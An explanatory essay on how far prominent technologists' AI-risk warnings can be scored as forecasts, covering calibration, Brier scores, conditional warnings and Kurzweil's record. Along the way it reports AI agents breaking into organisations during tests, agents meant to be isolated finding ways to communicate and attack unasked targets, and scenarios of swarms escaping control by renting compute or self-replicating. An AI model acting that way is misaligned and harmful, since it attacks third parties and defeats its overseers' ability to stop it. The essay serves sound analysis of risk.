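# How reliable are prominent technologists' public warnings about AI risk as forecasts?

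## What public warnings about AI say, and what a forecast is

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) have warned the public that it may put much of the workforce out of a job, make large cyberattacks easy or kill everyone on Earth. A warning here is a public statement that something harmful may happen, usually made to prompt action. A forecast is a statement about the future clear enough that people can later judge it true or false, ideally with a date and a probability. Listeners often take warnings for forecasts. Whether they are right to depends on what the speaker committed to and on how similar predictions have turned out.

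### The warnings of September 2026

Many warnings came in September 2026, after a summer of incidents. In July OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of the startup Hugging Face. Days later its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed that three of its own models had broken into three other organisations during testing, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter that month asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

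On 8 September, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the central passage of his post on X, which said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Two researchers still at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger leads the company's alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade" and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Two days after the resignation, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views.

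On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive added his own public warning. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable. Amodei's first reason was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. His second was the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared what a more capable swarm might do. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company with the same access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and governments would seek a global arrangement.

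His competitors answered within hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed early that afternoon that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct that evening. None of the three said what "slow" would mean. David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the call to slow down was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms shape to suit themselves.

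### Seventy-five years of similar statements

The fear that machines will take control dates from the early years of computing. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He didn't say in what year this would happen or how likely it was.

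*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warns that human criticism of what machines do may come too late to matter, because machines act far faster than people. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), offered modest evidence for this. He cited checkers programs that learned from their own games and, after 10 to 20 hours, beat the people who had written them.

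In October 2014 Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In March 2023 Musk and others signed an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Amodei now writes that a pause made little sense then, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton were among those who signed it.

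Numerical estimates then became common. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) collected several estimates of what insiders call p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Musk has put it at about 20%, Amodei at 10% to 25%, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who now runs his own laboratory, thinks it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told CNN in August 2026 that the probability was between 10% and 20%, and that anyone who gives such a figure "is really just making a wild guess".

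Amodei had made a similar disclaimer in January. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "powerful AI", a system smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, might be one or two years away, and that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". But he also wrote that he did not mean anything in the essay to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". Over seventy-five years, the warnings have come to look more like forecasts, with percentages and deadlines that Turing and Wiener did not give. Yet at least two of the best-known speakers tell their audience not to rely on the numbers.

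### Who is speaking

Prominent technologists speak from different positions. Company heads such as Amodei, Altman and Musk see models before the public does and have firms to run. Famous researchers such as Hinton and LeCun have scientific reputations at stake. Investors such as Sacks have money in the industry and often play down the danger, which is also a claim about the future. Others are staff who resign. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that one of them, Coxon, gave up his equity to leave.

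Press accounts blur these positions. The Associated Press overview that ABC7 Los Angeles carried referred to two former Anthropic safety researchers, but only Coxon had left, while Hubinger and Marks still worked there. Someone who attacks a former employer has a different relation to the claim from someone who agrees with the attack but still works for the company.

### The five elements of a warning

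A complete warning has five elements: the harm, the date by which it may come, its probability, the condition that would prevent it (the part that begins with "unless") and the action the speaker asks for. Few warnings have all five. Three of the best known look like this:

| Element | Extinction statement, 2023 | Coxon, September 2026 | Hubinger, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Human extinction | AI "could kill us all" | AI kills all humans |
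| Date | None | End of the decade | Within a decade |
| Probability | None | "Could" | More than 10% |
| Condition | Implied: unless the world reduces the risk | None | None, though he notes the lack of an alignment plan |
| Action | Make it a global priority | None | None |

Public warnings about AI nearly always name a harm, though often loosely. Scribner notes that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Two people who both put the chance of doom at 20% may therefore be talking about different events.

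Some warnings include dates and probabilities, and others don't. The researcher Paul Christiano hinted at both when he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Nobody could later show that he was wrong, because "meaningful" might mean 2% or 40%. As worded, Coxon's sentence is a claim about what AI developers believe in 2026, so nothing that happens by 2030 will make it true or false.

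Warnings that don't recommend any action irritate people most. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for *Fortune*, complained that Coxon never said what anyone is supposed to do. But leaving out the conditions a forecast depends on obscures a warning's meaning more. Suppose a speaker thinks the chance of extinction is 20% if companies keep racing and 2% if governments slow them down, and considers a slowdown as likely as not. Her overall estimate is 11%, the average of the two. Another speaker may also put the chance at 11%, but think that nothing governments do will matter. The two report the same number but disagree about whether a slowdown is worth having, which is what a legislator would most want to know. When Hubinger writes "more than 10%", a reader cannot tell whether that estimate depends on what governments do.

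Amodei's September essay comes closer to including all five elements. It has a harm (a swarm of agents that takes over the internet), a period of 6 to 12 months, a condition and a plan, but no probability. He presented the harm as a "worry" about what such a swarm "could be capable of".

### What makes a statement a forecast

Wiener's article includes a forecast from friends of his who worked on chess programs. They expected a machine to play master chess "in from 10 to 25 years". Wiener declined to make a prediction himself because he was no chess expert. His friends' forecast could be checked because it gave a definite event and a time window. Belle, a machine from Bell Labs, earned a master's rating in 1983, inside that window. Wiener's warning that machines may escape their makers' control can't be checked in this way.

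A forecast's **horizon** is the time between making it and the date by which people can judge it. Horizons get lost when people repeat forecasts. If Hubinger's decade means ten years, his horizon runs to September 2036. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which criticizes the figure, gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030, which is closer to Coxon's. Nolan compared the same 10% with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, whose questions had no deadline. The typical respondent gave 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI, and 10% in answer to a question specifically about losing control of advanced systems. A 10% chance within ten years is much more alarming than a 10% chance at some point in the future.

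**Calibration** is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a single statement about extinction is almost impossible to grade. If one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and a sceptic gives 1%, they give survival a 90% and a 99% chance. Humanity's survival to 2036 would therefore favour the sceptic by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, and if extinction happened, nobody would be left to grade the forecasts. Readers have to judge a speaker's calibration from that person's other forecasts, about nearer and smaller events.

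A **base rate** is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and careful forecasters usually start with one. An insurer who knows only what town a house is in can begin with the number of fires there last year. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that extinction by AI has no such starting point, since nobody has observed one and no established field has a record of predicting one. Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, concludes that a percentage from a company's "alignment science lead" sounds like expert measurement when it is not. The objection is sound, but forecasters can still take a base rate from a wider class of events. Their estimate then depends heavily on which class they choose. Someone who starts from how often warnings about new technology have come true will probably reach a far lower estimate than someone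 who starts from what has happened to animals when a more intelligent species arrived.

A **false alarm** is a warning of harm that would not have come even if nobody had acted. If a town builds a levee after a flood warning and its streets stay dry, the warning may still have been correct. To find out, someone has to check whether the river rose high enough to flood the town without the levee.

A **superforecaster** is a person with a measured record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues used the term for roughly the top 2% of the volunteers they recruited for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The questions mostly concerned world politics and economics, and most were resolved within about a year. Superforecasters have therefore shown their skill mainly on short-range questions, and it is unclear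 how well that skill extends to events decades away.

### Three ways to hear a warning

Access to an unreleased AI model gives insiders good evidence about what that model can do, but weaker evidence about what the world will look like in ten years. Many people think listeners should defer to insiders because they know the most. VandeHei and Allen, who had talked with dozens of AI company employees over several months and found them increasingly frightened, reasonably call it "reckless" to dismiss people who see models before their release. In the same article, they rightly describe the warnings as vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

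Sceptics reply that the speakers have much to gain from higher company valuations or favourable regulation. This is a reason to look for evidence beyond the speakers' word, but it does not make their claims false.

Others think warnings should not be graded at all, because a warning is an argument for taking care. The mathematician Timothy Gowers holds a similar view. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new AI safety institute although he does not know how worried he ought to be. Because the stakes are so high, he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the problem. He reckons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

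The calculation is correct for a world of just over eight billion people, and it does not require believing that extinction is likely. But it assumes that the work would lower the probability by 0.1%. If the work lowered it by one in a million, the same multiplication would give about eight thousand lives, and there might well be a cheaper way to save them. Even the argument for care rests on rough forecasts of how likely the harm is and how much the proposed remedy would reduce it.

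## How to turn a warning into a claim that can be scored

To score a warning, someone must first rewrite it as a claim with a definite event, a date, a judge and a probability. They must do this before anyone knows the outcome, because afterwards people pick the reading that suits them. Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 is a good example because it is more detailed than most warnings. He wrote of his "worry" that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". The swarm would use a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely, and he put the damage at "potentially" hundreds of billions of dollars.

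### The claim behind the hedges

Amodei's sentence contains three hedges. "My worry" makes it a report of his state of mind, which would be accurate even if he put the chance at 1%. "Could be capable" makes it a claim about what a swarm might be able to do. "Potentially" makes the damage figure less definite. Without the hedges, the claim is that a swarm able to take over the internet will exist within 6 to 12 months.

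Amodei was also describing a swarm with "greater capabilities" than the agents that attacked Hugging Face but a similar level of misalignment, meaning a similar tendency to pursue things its makers did not intend. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could 'take over the entire Internet'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A capable enough swarm could take over the internet more or less by definition, so the real forecast is Amodei's estimate that AI might become that capable within a year.

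Press coverage left out much of this. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, wrote that swarms "could take over the internet as soon as six months from now", omitting the words "be capable of" and the later end of the window. On 27 September, when OpenAI was notifying dozens of organisations about incidents involving its agents, Duprey (2026), in *Dario Amodei Warned Rogue AI Bots Could Seize the 'Entire Internet.'*, suggested that this might give Amodei's prediction "some teeth". The period the prediction covered would not begin for more than five months. The incidents were good evidence that agents misbehave, but Amodei had already cited such incidents as his reason for worrying. Nobody had said in advance how many breaches, or how severe, would count as the prediction coming true.

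### Capability or event

Suppose a company builds a swarm in June 2027 that could take over the internet, but keeps it on an isolated network. The capability claim is then true and the event claim is false, and the public sees no sign of the swarm. So if September 2027 passes without a takeover, what Amodei wrote could still be true, though the prediction many readers took from it would be false.

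Testing a capability is harder than noticing an event, and the result depends on the test conditions. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, noted that the Hugging Face agents were in a pre-release hacking test with their safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous behaviour) turned off. The same agents might have failed with the classifiers on.

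Someone also has to decide what the test result means. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on the future, the question *Stephen Casper* is about whether a system with cyber abilities comparable to those of Mythos, an Anthropic model, will be widely available by the end of 2026. The answer is yes if "relevant experts, technical benchmarks, or industry consensus" recognise such a system. Experts and benchmarks could easily disagree, and the rule does not specify which would take precedence.

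### What "take over" means

Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, told Sabin that taking over the entire internet is nearly impossible because it runs on so many separate networks and technologies. Dhamani thought it was more useful to ask "what 'take over' means operationally".

The size of ordinary botnets helps in choosing a threshold for the test. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer on how frightening Amodei's botnet really is, reports that the Mirai malware infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and peaked above 600,000. In March 2026 the US Justice Department, together with German and Canadian authorities, moved against four botnets that had infected more than 3 million devices between them, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. Ordinary criminals could therefore meet a test that required one million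 devices. But even 3 million is less than a tenth of 1% of the devices online, so almost nothing could meet a test that took "the entire internet" literally.

A threshold based on damage gives a different answer. Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms "can actually cause many billions in damage today", since agents would only need to break into a few widely used software suppliers. If he is right and "take over" means billions of dollars in damage, the capability arrived ahead of schedule. If it means the hundreds of billions that Amodei named, it may not have. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reported Amodei's figure as "billions of dollars", which is a much lower threshold. A threshold based on disruption would be even easier to meet. Ortutay recalls that a cybersecurity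 firm's faulty software update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in 2024, although no takeover was involved.

Other objections concern resources. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because it runs on hijacked devices. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an AI swarm also needs models and computing power. Companies can monitor commercial models and cut them off, while attackers who use open models still have to pay for computing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that a takeover was "completely unrealistic" for a similar reason: the smartest models need huge data centres, and few places in the world could host them. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, said an agent could get round this by renting computers from a cloud company, perhaps with money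 it had managed to get, and its original maker could then no longer switch it off.

Lee and Thickstun's objections concern a swarm that has escaped human control. They matter much less in a laboratory test, where the company supplies the computing power and nobody is trying to shut the swarm down.

A rule must also say whose actions count. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents in the summer's incidents did what their makers had trained them to do, inside test environments with "extremely lax" security. Sabin reports that criminals and government hackers already use swarms of agents. A takeover ordered by a government hacking unit would be a different disaster from the one Amodei described, in which misaligned agents act on their own.

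Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* handles this problem well by copying a question from the forecasting site Metaculus on whether an AI system will replicate itself onto 50 or more devices before 2030. Both accidental and deliberate releases count, but the system must not rely on continued human control. At least 10 of the devices must belong to someone else, and at least one of the copies must also copy itself. These conditions leave little room for argument about the outcome. The 50-device threshold is low, though, since the Mirai botnet had 12,000 times as many devices at its peak.

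### Two versions of one warning

Six to 12 months from the essay's publication is 12 March to 12 September 2027. If a swarm took over the internet in January 2027, Amodei's timing would be slightly off, but it would be unreasonable to mark the warning wrong, so the scoring rule should count anything that happens before the closing date of 12 September 2027. A harder problem is that a swarm might become capable of a takeover in August 2027 and not act until 2028. A claim that a takeover will happen by the closing date is therefore harder to satisfy than a claim that a swarm will be capable of one by then.

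The judge must have access to the evidence and no stake in the answer. A national cybersecurity agency could judge whether a predicted event has happened. Judging whether a model has a predicted capability requires someone inside the companies, because the strongest models may never be public. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposed in September could do this, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has begun working with some.

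With these decisions made, the warning might become either of two claims:

> Version 1 is about capability. By 12 September 2027, outside evaluators at an AI company will report that a group of the company's agents, with safeguards off, took control of at least half the devices on an isolated test network built to resemble the internet and held them for a week against human defenders.

In version 2, the predicted event is a report by a national cybersecurity agency, published by 12 September 2027, that AI agents operating without continued human control kept control of at least 10 million devices belonging to other people for a week.

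Both are fair readings of Amodei, but one could easily turn out true and the other false. If a swarm passes the test and stays on its isolated network, Version 1 is true and Version 2 is false. If no company runs such an expensive test and a swarm then escapes, Version 1 is false and Version 2 is true. Someone who bet on the wrong version could be right about the danger and still lose. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* calls resolution criteria "the small print" and notes that prediction-market users now have a rude word for people who make a far-sighted bet and lose it on a technicality.

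The last missing part is a probability, which Amodei did not give and nobody else can supply for him. To show how scoring works, suppose a warner gives Version 2 a 20% chance and a sceptic gives it 2%.

### The Brier score

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a lower score is better.

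| Forecast for Version 2 | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Warner, 20% | (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 | 0.20² = 0.04 |
| Sceptic, 2% | (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604 | 0.02² = 0.0004 |
| Someone who flips a coin, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Forecasters get the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe. If the true probability is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score, where lower is better, is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves the same result with calculus. If the true probability is 20% and someone scores the forecasts, a forecaster who says 20% can expect a score of 0.16, one who exaggerates to 50% can expect 0.25, and one who says 0% can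 expect 0.20.

Published scores use different scales. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, so its scores run from 0 to 2, and a 50–50 guess on a yes-or-no question earns 0.5. Raw scores also mislead when people have answered different questions, because forecasters can lower their scores by choosing easier ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for this by comparing each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question. That correction is seldom possible with public figures, who choose their own subjects and rarely the same ones.

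### Skill against a baseline

In a desert where it rains on 1% of days, a person who forecasts a 1% chance of rain every day will get a Brier score of about 0.01 without knowing any meteorology. Forecasters therefore measure skill as the improvement over a simple baseline. The Brier skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the baseline's score. If the baseline scores 0.16 and the forecaster scores 0.12, the skill score is 0.25, meaning the forecaster's error is a quarter lower than the baseline's. A negative skill score means the baseline did better.

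How good a forecast looks depends on the baseline it is compared with. *Predicting Failures of Point Forecasts* (2011) uses the frequency of the event. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* describes a minimal baseline, an "uninformed judge" who thinks every answer is equally likely. The second baseline is far easier to beat when the event is rare.

Technology forecasts have two natural baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". For Version 2, "no change" means a probability close to zero, because no AI swarm has held anywhere near 10 million devices. The trend baseline is less clear. The four botnets of March 2026 averaged about 750,000 devices each, not much more than Mirai ten years earlier, though one may have been far larger than the rest. Extending the trend in botnet size gives almost the same probability as "no change". Extending the trend in AI abilities gives a higher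 probability, and Amodei thinks that trend has become steeper since the summer.

Assuming "no change" has been a bad way to forecast AI progress. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, during the year. AI did solve one, so a 5% forecast scored 0.9025. A "no change" forecaster would have said about 0% and scored about 1, the worst possible score. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. So a warner who correctly predicts fast progress has shown skill only if she did better than someone who extended the trend.

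### Why rare dangers are hard to score

The Brier score can favour people who dismiss a real danger. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a true probability of one in ten. On average, a forecaster who calls the event impossible scores 0.1, and one who gives it a one in four chance scores about 0.11. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster who dismissed the danger wins. A forecast of one in ten would beat both, with 0.09, but speakers seldom hit the true value, and then the choice of scoring rule decides who looks better.

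Some forecasters instead use a logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened. Someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad score. This method suits disasters better, but anyone using it has to adjust forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% first, and *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* found that these were not uncommon.

Average scores can also hide skill at rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 100 questions, half about events with a 50% base rate and half about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the other questions scores about 0.125, where lower is better. One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good on the other questions scores about 0.1, although someone worried about catastrophe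 should prefer the first forecaster.

The biggest obstacle is the time it takes to tell two forecasts apart. Suppose one speaker gives a disaster a 10% chance in each period and another gives it 1%. Each period without a disaster favours the second speaker by only 1.1 to 1, the same ratio that humanity's survival to 2036 would give. If the periods are independent, the ratios multiply, and it takes 32 such periods for the record to favour the second speaker by 20 to 1. If a period is a year, the dispute could last until 2058. If it is a month, settling the dispute would take less than three years, but 10% a month is a much more extreme claim than 10% a year.

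A single disaster, by contrast, would favour the first speaker by 10 to 1, enough to offset about 24 quiet periods. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same, which is surely untrue of AI, so the quiet years before 2026 are weak evidence about the models of 2027.

Scoring has to include the months when nothing happened. People often check forecasts only after something terrible has happened, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that under this habit "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". If journalists look up old warnings only after a large cyberattack, someone who warned of one every month will seem to have predicted it.

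### Warnings with an "unless"

A conditional warning is a warning that harm will follow unless people act. Amodei's warning is conditional. In his November essay he rejects the idea that building AI carries "some fixed, random probability of disaster" and argues that the size of the risk depends on what people choose to do. If companies slow down and the internet survives, he can fairly say that nobody tested his warning.

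A speaker can partly solve this by giving two forecasts, one in case companies slow down and one in case they don't. Only the forecast whose condition is met gets a score. Prediction markets do something similar when they refund bets whose condition was never met. The condition needs to be defined as carefully as the event. For example, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks in November, and people could disagree about whether that was a slowdown.

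Even a perfect pair of forecasts does not show what the slowdown would achieve. In Alexander's election example, if the Democrats win because the economy is already bad, their win will predict a bad economy without causing it. The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose the next models are equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and governments impose a slowdown in 80% of the dangerous cases but only 20% of the safe ones. Suppose also that a slowdown halves the chance of disaster, from 10% to 5% with dangerous models and from 1% to 0.5% with safe ones. A perfect forecaster would then give a 4.1% chance of disaster if there is a slowdown and 2.8% if there is not, and a legislator could easily conclude that slowing down makes things worse.

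To avoid this, the forecaster can give four numbers, one pair for dangerous models and one for safe models. Alexander suggests extending the method to many more background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which are far too many for a person to forecast but would take an AI forecaster little compute. Nobody has yet studied how well this works. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones. The institute is now trying the idea out on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

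### Warnings that prevent their own harm

A self-defeating warning prompts the action that keeps it from coming true. From the outside it looks the same as a false alarm, and people still argue about which of the two the year-2000 computer bug warnings were. The same forecast also gets the same Brier score in both cases. Someone who gave a 20% chance of disaster scores 0.04 if none happens, whether the danger was imaginary or thousands of engineers worked to prevent it.

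The best way to tell a harm that was prevented from a false alarm is to compare places that acted on the warning with places that did not. Ortutay notes that a company like Google could strengthen its defences quickly, while schools, hospitals and water systems may take years to patch their software. If swarms keep breaking into the slow organisations but fail against the prepared ones, the danger was real and the preparation worked. If swarms breach neither group, the warning was probably a false alarm.

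"Probably" is needed because organisations that act early differ from the rest in other ways, and Aguirre doubts that an AI system would have a clear motive to hack a hospital unless money or politics were involved. Protecting some machines also helps protect the others, because a worm that cannot get into most of the network has fewer machines from which to attack the rest. The comparison works only for harms that can strike some places and spare others, so it cannot be used for a takeover of the entire internet.

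### Warnings that nobody could score afterwards

In Manifold's market *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible*, Anthropic was at 55% and OpenAI at 48%. The rules explain in detail how to assign responsibility if the decisive AI system had improved itself, but no winner could ever collect, so the prices need not match what anyone believes.

A partial remedy is to score earlier indicators, events that should happen first if the warning is right. Seismologists similarly test their models on the many small earthquakes instead of waiting for a great one. An indicator is useful only if the two sides make different predictions about it. Aguirre and Thickstun disagree about an internet takeover, but both treat self-replication as a key step. Aguirre's account requires an agent that spreads to other people's hardware, and Thickstun says the fear would seem more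 realistic if there were evidence that a model could do this. An autonomous system that copied itself across other people's computers should change Thickstun's mind, and repeated failures to produce one should reduce Aguirre's confidence.

The Metaculus question measures almost exactly this, but its threshold of 50 devices may be too low to separate warners from sceptics. The Manifold copy of the question stood at 82% in April 2025. If a warner gives 95% and a sceptic gives 82%, a yes favours the warner by less than 1.2 to 1. Their forecasts would probably differ more on a question that required 10,000 devices and a month of survival, so the answer would be better evidence about whom to believe.

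## How famous technology predictions turned out

Few people who made famous predictions about technology attached probabilities to them, so nobody can calculate their Brier scores. Graders instead collect someone's old predictions, decide which came true and report the percentage. The result depends heavily on the grader. Published figures for the American inventor Ray Kurzweil range from 7% to 86%.

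### Kurzweil's predictions, marked four times

Kurzweil has published dated predictions since 1990. Most rest on the idea that technological progress is exponential and speeds itself up. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he began studying rates of change because he saw that technology businesses often fail when their products work but come too late. He puts his own accuracy at 86%, with 127 of 147 predictions correct. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, classed 115 of those 127 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off.

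Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, found in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that Ray Kurzweil's predictions were much less accurate than Kurzweil had claimed. He took 172 predictions about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and volunteers marked them as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Among nine volunteers, 42% of the marks were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. The corresponding figures for a separate group from the volunteering site Youtopia were 30% and 57%. Armstrong called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

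Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020, when 34 volunteers graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that 52% of the grades were "false", and that false and weakly false grades together outnumbered true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. He still rated Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

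The 7% comes from Dan Luu, a software engineer who in 2022 checked Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions, which Diamandis had cited as evidence for the 86%. Luu found 4 of 59 correct. Adding a few doubtful items made it 7 of 62, or 11%.

Much of the gap comes from how each grader divided the text into predictions. Luu marks predictions "as written", so every part must be true. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books, and Luu marked this wrong because only the book-sized ones were in use. This rule is defensible but strict. A forecaster with an independent 60% chance of getting each part right would get all of a three-part prediction right only 22% of the time.

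The wording of the predictions also varied between assessments. Armstrong's volunteers gave their second-best average mark to the statement that people would try to protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption while privacy remained a major political issue. The Wikipedia list combined a similar claim with the prediction that public places and workplaces would be monitored everywhere and all actions recorded permanently, and Luu marked the whole item false.

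Kurzweil's own figure would still be 78% if the 12 predictions that were a year or two off counted as wrong, so most of the disagreement is about what counts as having happened, not about dates. A reader who commented on Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil called a product "common" once anybody could buy it.

Counting marks also gives a different result from counting predictions. About 12% of the marks for 2019 were "true", but when Luu averaged the marks for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 came out close to "true". Luu calls the total of all marks meaningless, partly because volunteers skipped items, but 24 of the 34 volunteers marked every 2019 prediction. Luu is right that 12% of marks is not 12% of predictions, but averaging also distorts the result. If 28 volunteers mark a prediction true and 6 mark it false, the average rounds to "weakly true". The same effect helped Kurzweil,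 because only 32 predictions (30%) averaged close to "false", although 52% of the marks were "false". By either method, he was wrong far more often than right about 2019.

Kurzweil's correct predictions were often safe ones. Luu points to the forecasts that there would be no global economic collapse and that cochlear implants would be widely used by 2019. A forecaster who extended existing trends would have got both right. Hindsight can make predictions look safer than they were, though. The volunteers gave their highest rating to the prediction that the human underclass would still be an issue in 2019, which Armstrong defended as less obvious in 1999, when many people expected utopian changes.

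Some of Kurzweil's wrong predictions were only early. In 2020 another commenter on Armstrong's first grading noted that several software predictions, such as real-time captions and machine translation in ordinary conversation, had come true only in the previous few years, while Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology. Kurzweil also predicted that by 2019 computers would be making their own art and music in every field, which Luu marked as false. A few years later, programs that did so were in everyday use. Armstrong proposed grading the 2019 list again in 2029, in case Kurzweil was ten years early, and in 2039, in case he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. But most items on the list stay true once they become true, so a later grading will almost certainly give a better score.

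### Futurists from Wikipedia's list

Kurzweil was one of several people Luu graded to learn which methods of prediction work. Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people by their results. None of these futurists did well. For comparison, Luu then added people remembered for having been right.

| Forecaster | How Luu chose them | What Luu graded | Result |
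|---|---|---|---|
| Michio Kaku, physicist | Wikipedia | About half of *Visions* (1997) | 3% correct |
| Ray Kurzweil | Wikipedia | Wikipedia's list of his predictions | 7% |
| Patrick Dixon, business author | Wikipedia | *Futurewise* (1998) | 10% |
| John Naisbitt | Wikipedia | Part of *Megatrends* | Too vague; the one concrete prediction was wrong |
| Alvin Toffler | Wikipedia | *Future Shock* (1970) | Mostly too vague |
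| Jacque Fresco, Buckminster Fuller, Gerard O'Neill | Wikipedia | A few predictions whose dates had passed | None correct |
| Steve Yegge, programmer | Memory | Nine predictions from 2004 | 50% |
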